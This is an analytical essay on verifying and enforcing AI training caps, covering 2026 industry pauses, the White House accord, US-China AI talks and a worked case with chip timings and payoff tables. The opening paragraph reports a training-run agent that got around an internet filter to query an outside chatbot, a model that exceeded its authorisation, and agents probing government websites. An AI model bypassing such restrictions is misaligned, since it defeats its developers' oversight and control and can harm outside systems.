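OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use in which its most capable models could operate tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the decision to incidents over the summer in which agents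 had probed American government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI and Anthropic held back some training at around the same time, but these pauses were not parallel measures. None of the reported reasons concerned a competitor's actions, and neither company is reported to have made its pause depend on the other's. The pauses were closer to what a party to a cap should do when it discovers its own accidental breach, which is to stop, tell the other parties and repair the fault. The companies did this without a treaty and while competing with each other.

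But the August pauses were short. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of the seven-month lead that Finke thinks the United States has over China. A company can accept such a delay to fix a security problem that threatens its own systems and reputation. Whether it would hold back for a year while a rival trained a larger model is much less clear, and Anthropic's policy suggests that it might not. Outsiders also had to rely on the companies' own accounts of what they had stopped.

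### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a partial remedy on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Under his plan, companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them, then coordinate how fast they advanced, and finally governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

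Anthropic could promise unilaterally to admit evaluators because that would be a much smaller sacrifice than stopping. Evaluators could still make a later agreement on pace more practical. OpenAI needs rigorous confirmation before it relaxes its safeguards, and Anthropic needs strong evidence about its competitors before its promise to match them takes effect. Evaluators inside each company could supply both, if the companies let them share what they find. They might also discover a failure that releases OpenAI from its ordinary standard, which is a reason to decide beforehand what follows from an evaluator's report, much as Daley recommends for governments. Evaluators at two companies cannot vouch for the rest of the industry, least of all for developers in China.

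On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Five days after the signing, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

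None of the reported measures limits training. If one company failed to appoint an auditor, the others would lose little by keeping theirs, so the accord might survive many broken promises. It is shallow in the sense used by Downs and colleagues, and good compliance with it would be little evidence that the same companies would obey a cap on training. An auditor could still be useful later if a cap required someone to inspect a company's training records.

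### Washington and Beijing

Four days before the accord, the United States and China made a modest arrangement of their own. After Xi visited the White House in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Neither quoted passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. If China reported a dangerous training accident after three weeks, the United States could object to the delay but could not point to a rule that China had broken.

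Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in more detail on 10 November. The two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Standing Consultative Commission similarly let Washington and Moscow raise suspicions in private, but it had two agreements to apply. The new dialogue can clear up a misunderstanding but cannot settle whether anyone has complied, because the two sides have not agreed any limits on AI.

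For the same reason, the governments have little to suspend. Either one could punish the other by no longer attending the dialogue or using the channel, but it would lose a source of warning when relations were at their worst. The United States and Russia faced a similar choice after New START's notifications stopped, and they continued to announce missile launches under separate agreements. Keeping an incident channel legally separate from any future cap would be sensible, because a party could then suspend the cap without also cutting off the warnings.

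Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. Even on Bessent's version, the parties would need to settle what makes an operation "major" and how much a human must do to be "involved", and the dispute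 over the SS-19 began with a similarly undefined word.

The day after the meeting, Trump went further and announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

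Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China could still buy was the H200, which required a licence. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips.

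No agreement on AI obliged Washington to sell the chips, so it could impose these controls without a breach. But the more it restricts in advance, the less it can threaten to withhold if China later breaks a training cap. It could still offer to relax the controls in stages in return for inspections or limits on training. That offer will lose value as China makes more of its own chips, which would also be harder for outsiders to count than imported ones. Trump acknowledged part of the problem when he said that if the United States didn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".

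Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They also have to deal with a trade truce that will expire on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

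## Suspending or keeping a training cap, a worked case

The company pledges and government talks of 2025 and 2026 set no limit on training runs that one country could accuse another of breaking. Suppose that countries A and B have now adopted the ceiling in the MIRI draft, 10²⁴ FLOP per training run, which is a hundredth of the cap in the earlier examples. A then finds evidence that somebody in B has exceeded it. How A should respond depends on how long such a run takes, whether a larger model helps its owner or endangers everyone, and who in B was responsible.

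The chip speeds, deadlines and detection limits in this case come from published work, but the payoffs are invented. None of the drafts specifies how A should respond to each kind of breach, so the outcomes are inferences from the drafts' rules and the earlier disputes.

### A run that takes a week

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. They assume a low-precision number format and chips working at half their maximum speed, which gives a speed per chip about two and a half times the round figure used earlier. At that speed, 1,600 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about a week, and they would cost roughly $50 million at 2025 prices.

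Such a site would be hard to find if B hid it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) concluded in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a hotel's. In one test they cite, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. A site with 1,600 chips would draw about 1.6 megawatts.

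| H100 chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 3 × 10²⁴ | Time for 10²⁶ | How visible a hidden site would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | Almost a year | 32 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 35 days | 3.2 years | Looks like an ordinary commercial building |
| 1,600 | 7 days | 22 days | 2 years | Much the same |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.5 days | 117 days | Usually detectable, unless B disguises it |
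| 100,000 | 3 hours | 8 hours | 12 days | Difficult to disguise |

The times assume that chips lose no efficiency when more of them work together, so the estimates for the largest clusters are too short. Newer chips would shorten all the times.

Suppose A complains on the day B starts a run of 10²⁴ on 1,600 chips. Under the draft, B has five days to explain, and then 24 hours to open the site once the Council calls for an inspection. Even if the Council decided immediately, the run would be 82% complete when the inspectors arrived. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ would be only 27% complete, so they could still stop it. On 10,000 chips, both runs would have finished by then. The draft's separate limit of 10²³ for further training of an existing model is even easier to exceed unnoticed. The 1,600 chips would reach it in under 18 hours, and B has 36 hours just to acknowledge the complaint.

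A training run would finish long before a notice period ended. If A waited the three months that Article 65 of the Vienna Convention normally requires before suspending the treaty, B could complete 12 more runs at the limit with its 1,600 chips. B could complete 16 during the four months' notice of withdrawal that Finke recommends, and about 50 during the twelve months' notice in the MIRI draft. A would therefore have to claim urgency or begin with measures that need no notice.

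A higher cap would give the inspectors more time. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that limit the size of a run, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Even with 100,000 chips, a run would take almost four months to reach 10²⁷. A lower cap would make the first dispute come earlier and concern a smaller model, but it would not let B reach 10²⁷ any sooner. Since algorithms have been improving about threefold a year, a run at three times the cap is worth roughly one year of progress. B would then need two years to train a model of 10²⁶ on 1,600 chips, but only 12 days on 100,000. A should therefore care less about the size of the first overrun than about how many chips B could use for the next one.

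### When resuming training is a credible threat

Suppose that a larger model mainly helps its owner. If only one side exceeds the cap, it gains 3 and the other loses 3. If both exceed it, neither leads, and each loses 1 because of what it spent on the race.

| A larger model brings an advantage | B keeps to the cap | B exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the cap | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −3, B gets 3 |
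| A exceeds the cap | A gets 3, B gets −3 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B exceeds the cap, A does better by exceeding it too (−1) than by staying under it (−3). B can see this, and A's response would turn B's gain of 3 into a loss of 1, so the threat to resume training is credible and would hurt B, much as with missiles. But A would also gain 3 by resuming training if the evidence were mistaken and B had complied, so A's government has a motive to believe weak evidence.

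Now suppose that every model above the cap might cause a disaster, and that each side loses 5 from this risk for every such model, whoever trains it. Everything else stays the same.

| A larger model also endangers everyone | B keeps to the cap | B exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the cap | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −8, B gets −2 |
| A exceeds the cap | A gets −2, B gets −8 | A gets −11, B gets −11 |

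After a breach by B, A gets −8 if it holds back and −11 if it also resumes training. Resuming would hurt B badly, but it would leave A 3 worse off, so B has reason to doubt that A would do it. In this table B also harms itself by breaching, which is why Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory. A deliberate breach suggests that B does not accept these payoffs. It may think the danger is small, or that the lead is worth more than 3.

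If each large model lowers both sides' payoffs by *d*, A gets −3 − *d* by holding back and −1 − 2*d* by following, so it follows only if *d* is below 2. B gets 3 − *d* by breaching alone, which is a gain if *d* is below 3. When *d* is between 2 and 3, a range that falls between the two tables, B gains by breaching but A does better by holding back than by following. At 2.5, for example, B gains 0.5. A then needs a penalty that does not involve a second large model.

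According to Daley, a government that is ahead has little reason to accept monitoring in the first place if it expects a large lead to be lasting and decisive. In the first table, that would mean replacing the 3 with a much larger number, which no later punishment may outweigh. His proposal assumes that neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly.

### What A can withhold from B alone

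A's other means of pressure is withholding things B gets from A. Suppose A and B are the United States and China, the two initial members of the MIRI draft's Council.

| What A can withhold | When B would feel it | Complication under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Gradually, as B's chips age | B can block transfers to A as well |
| Chip-making equipment | Over several years | Every transfer already needs the consent of both |
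| Market access for B's AI services | Within weeks or months | None specific; the draft expects trade restrictions to come before force |
| Approval of B's runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The same day | B can refuse to approve A's runs |
| A's chip registers | At the next update, up to 90 days later | The draft's Technical Body shares whatever it receives with both countries |
| Access for B's inspectors to A's sites | At once | A's own runs above 10²² need those inspectors' approval |

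Chip sales are the easiest to cut. The draft presumes that the Technical Body will approve a sale between parties, but it doesn't require anyone to sell. The Body must also approve each transfer, with 14 days' notice, and any Council member can veto its decisions. A could therefore stop its own sales to B and veto other countries' sales.

Withholding data and inspections from B would be harder for A than it was under New START, where Washington could simply stop sending Moscow its figures. Under the draft, A reports to a common body that may not keep anything from B. To deprive B of the registers, A would have to stop reporting altogether, and every other party would lose them too. If A sent B's inspectors home, it could no longer lawfully carry out its own medium-sized runs. A treaty could avoid these problems by having each country send its most sensitive records directly to the others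 and by letting a neutral inspector approve runs during a dispute.

A cannot divide the cap in this way, just as the NATO countries could not exceed their tank limits towards Russia alone. If the agreement had only two parties, the law would let A suspend the cap after a material breach, but suspending it would still affect countries that had committed no breach.

Withholding chips penalises B but leaves it with enough to keep training. Suppose B has 100,000 H100s and loses a quarter of them each year because it cannot replace them. After four years it would still have about 32,000, enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in nine hours. Refusing to approve B's medium-sized runs works much faster, but only on runs that B declares.

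### Remedies for a finished model

If A learns of the run too late to stop it, B has a trained model, a file it can copy. This changes Iklé's arithmetic. With a gain of 100 and a detection chance of 0.8, a penalty above 25 was enough as long as A could restore the balance. If B keeps the whole gain after detection, the penalty must exceed 125, the gain divided by the chance of detection.

Deleting the model would remove the gain, but A could not confirm that B had deleted every copy. Scher and Thiergart explain that monitoring every copy of a model in use is difficult because the monitors would have to know about all of them. They think it more promising to stop the model from leaving a data centre and to watch that data centre closely. That works only if the security is in place before anybody makes a copy. If B trained the model in secret, A would have to rely on B's word that it had been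 deleted, supported by interviews and whistleblowers. Deletion is still worth demanding, because a hidden copy is less useful than an open one. B could not offer a hidden copy to millions of users without a large number of chips, and a witness could later expose it. But a small group could probably run it on 16 H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored.

Chips are much easier to check. Inspectors can count the ones B surrenders, and the draft requires them to supervise and certify the destruction of any chips B scraps. But the 1,600 chips used for the run cost only about $50 million, so with a 0.8 chance of detection, losing them would deter B only if the model was worth less than $40 million to it. A would therefore have to ask for more chips than B had used.

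B could also accept a lower limit for a time. If it had trained a model at three times the cap, the parties might hold its later runs to a third of the cap for a year. If algorithms kept improving at their past rate, this would roughly offset the head start. But the draft restricts research on algorithms, which could slow progress, so the lower limit might have to last longer. Inspectors could enforce it through the approvals that medium-sized runs already need. They should also refuse any further training of the forbidden model, since B could otherwise keep improving it in runs of up to 10²³ operations each.

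Closer inspection is most useful if it slows the next run. Scher and Thiergart describe a limit on the connections between chips. Groups of 128 chips would have fast internal links and slow links to everything else, so the groups could answer users' questions but could not efficiently train together. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. A single group would take 91 days to reach 10²⁴, compared with a week for all 1,600 chips, so the complaint procedure would have time to work.

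If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the draft requires the operator to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the most dependable check, because the operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. A could therefore be fairly sure that B's declared chips were idle but quite unsure whether B still had the model.

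A may want to test the model before B deletes it, since the response should depend on what the model can do. Scher and Thiergart discuss secure computing environments that would run only tests both sides had approved and would reveal neither side's secrets. They warn that current chips may not be secure enough to withstand a determined government, and that the tests are immature. Keeping the model sealed for a short time before deletion seems reasonable if B has declared it, but makes less sense if B has already had months to copy it.

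### A miscounted run

Suppose B's engineers counted two low-precision operations as one. The draft counts each in full, so a run they recorded as 9 × 10²³ operations actually used 1.8 × 10²⁴. The run had prior approval, and A's inspectors had accepted the engineers' estimate.

Continued compliance is clearly best here. The cap, inspections and chip sales all continue while B corrects its records. If A suspended the whole agreement, it would lose the registers that could show whether the mistake was genuine, and B could lawfully use the site for something much larger. Matching the breach would be almost as bad, because A would train a second oversized model in response to an unintended breach, which could not deter another calculation error.

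Some parallel measures would still help, mainly because A's legislators may not believe the breach was a mistake. B could hand over the model for testing and subtract the excess, 8 × 10²³, from its next run. In return, A would confirm in writing that it considered the matter closed, and would check its own sites for the same error. B would lose little under this arrangement, so its engineers would have no reason to hide the next mistake. The agreement could also encourage parties to report mistakes by lifting the draft's presumption of intent for any party that reports itself within, say, a week.

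### A company acting without its government

Suppose a company in B secretly starts a run of 3 × 10²⁴ on 1,600 rented chips. Under the draft, B's government must not permit such runs by anyone in its jurisdiction, so ignorance does not fully excuse it. But B's government is also the only authority that can raid the building.

A should complain at once and see what B does, because the run would not pass the cap until the eighth day. If A noticed the run on the first day and B stopped it on the sixth, the run would have used about 8 × 10²³ operations. The company would have broken the rule on prior approval, but it would not have trained a model above the cap. B would be acting like a partner if it stopped the run within days, but if it spent those five days asking for better evidence, it might be protecting the company or using it as a front.

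Suspending the whole agreement would release B from its duty to stop the company just when A needed B to act. Matching the breach would require A to let one of its own companies do the same, and each company would then stand to gain from the other's misconduct. Cutting off chip sales to all of B would punish firms that had complied. A and its friends could instead refuse chips and cloud services to the company and its suppliers, and leave other trade with B unchanged.

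As parallel measures, B would seize the hardware, prosecute those responsible and open the company's other sites to inspectors. A would lift the restrictions on the suppliers as B completed each step. The cap would stay in force throughout. Attribution could be hard if the company had spread the run over several firms or countries. Daley treats attribution as a separate problem from finding a secret site. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training can be spread over many sites with little loss of efficiency. Under that assumption, ten sites of 160 chips each could do the work in three weeks, and there might be no single operator who knew what the whole run was for.

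### A concealed state project

In the third version, the 1,600 chips never appeared on B's register. An engineer who has defected tells A that a state laboratory used them to train a model of 3 × 10²⁴. B denies it and uses its seat on the Council to block an inspection.

| Response | The cap | Inspections | Chip trade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full suspension | Lapses for both | Lapse, so A loses its count of B's declared chips | A is free to stop it | B can now train openly on all its chips |
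| Continued compliance | A keeps to it | Continue at declared sites | Continues | B keeps the model and loses nothing |
| Matching | A trains one model of about the same size | Continue if B allows it | Continues | Adds a second model and relies on a guess about the first |
| Parallel measures | A keeps to it while B returns in stages | Extend to the hidden site | A stops sales, then resumes them in stages | Cannot start until B admits that the site exists |

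A could not rule out further sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. They think further work could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The chips in this case would be less than 0.2% of that million.

A should probably keep to the cap, keep its inspectors in place, and withhold as much as it can from B alone. It could start with chip sales and approvals for medium-sized runs. It should say exactly what B must do to restore them, beginning with allowing access to the site and moving the hidden chips to a monitored facility. These penalties would be unilateral at first but would become parallel measures if B began to cooperate. To make an admission easier, A might accept a late declaration without demanding a confession, much as Shultz was ready to make it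 less humiliating for the Soviets to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar.

Fast training reduces the risk of waiting. With 10,000 chips of its own, A could match B's model in under four days. B's advantage is therefore small as long as A keeps its chips and knows how to use them, and A loses little by spending a month examining the evidence. This argument fails if B has found a better algorithm that A lacks, or if the model can speed up B's research. It also weakens with each further secret training run.

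If A believes the first payoff table, it should say in advance how large a known lead would make it suspend the cap. If it believes the second, that threat is not credible, and the sales and approvals A can withhold must be worth more to B than the secret programme. B may value the programme more, which would leave A in the position the United States was in with the SS-25, a finished weapon that Moscow wanted to keep.

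### Open repudiation

Finally, suppose B announces that it no longer accepts the cap, expels the inspectors and starts training on 100,000 chips. It could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. A does not need to prove anything, because repudiation is a material breach by definition.

A loses nothing by suspending its inspection and data duties towards B, since B has already ended its own. A should stop selling chips to B the same day, because B would now use every one of them in the race. The two tables lead to opposite conclusions about whether A should also exceed the cap. If the larger model mainly brings an advantage, A has to resume training within weeks or fall behind. If the model endangers everyone, joining the race adds to the danger, and A does better to keep the cap with whichever countries still observe it while trying to slow B down.

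Matching would be a sensible compromise in the first case if A could see how far B had exceeded the cap. Reagan could promise to stay within Soviet totals because satellites could count launchers, but satellites could not show A the size of B's model. A would probably overestimate it, and B would have the same difficulty with A. To limit the resulting escalation, A could publish a ceiling, announcing that it would train one model of up to 10²⁶ and then stop for six months if B did too. It could invite observers to confirm that it had done so.

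Parallel measures could still bring both sides back under the cap, but B would have to want to regain something it had lost. The easiest first step is for both sides to switch off their largest sites on the same day, with inspectors at each site to confirm the shutdown. Neither side would have to reveal its models or admit fault, and either could restart within hours if the other cheated. Chip sales could resume once the sites had stayed off for an agreed period.

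The parties would then have to find and register the chips again. The draft allows 120 days for the original count, which is long enough for 100,000 running chips to reach 10²⁷. B's large sites should therefore stay off until the recount is finished.
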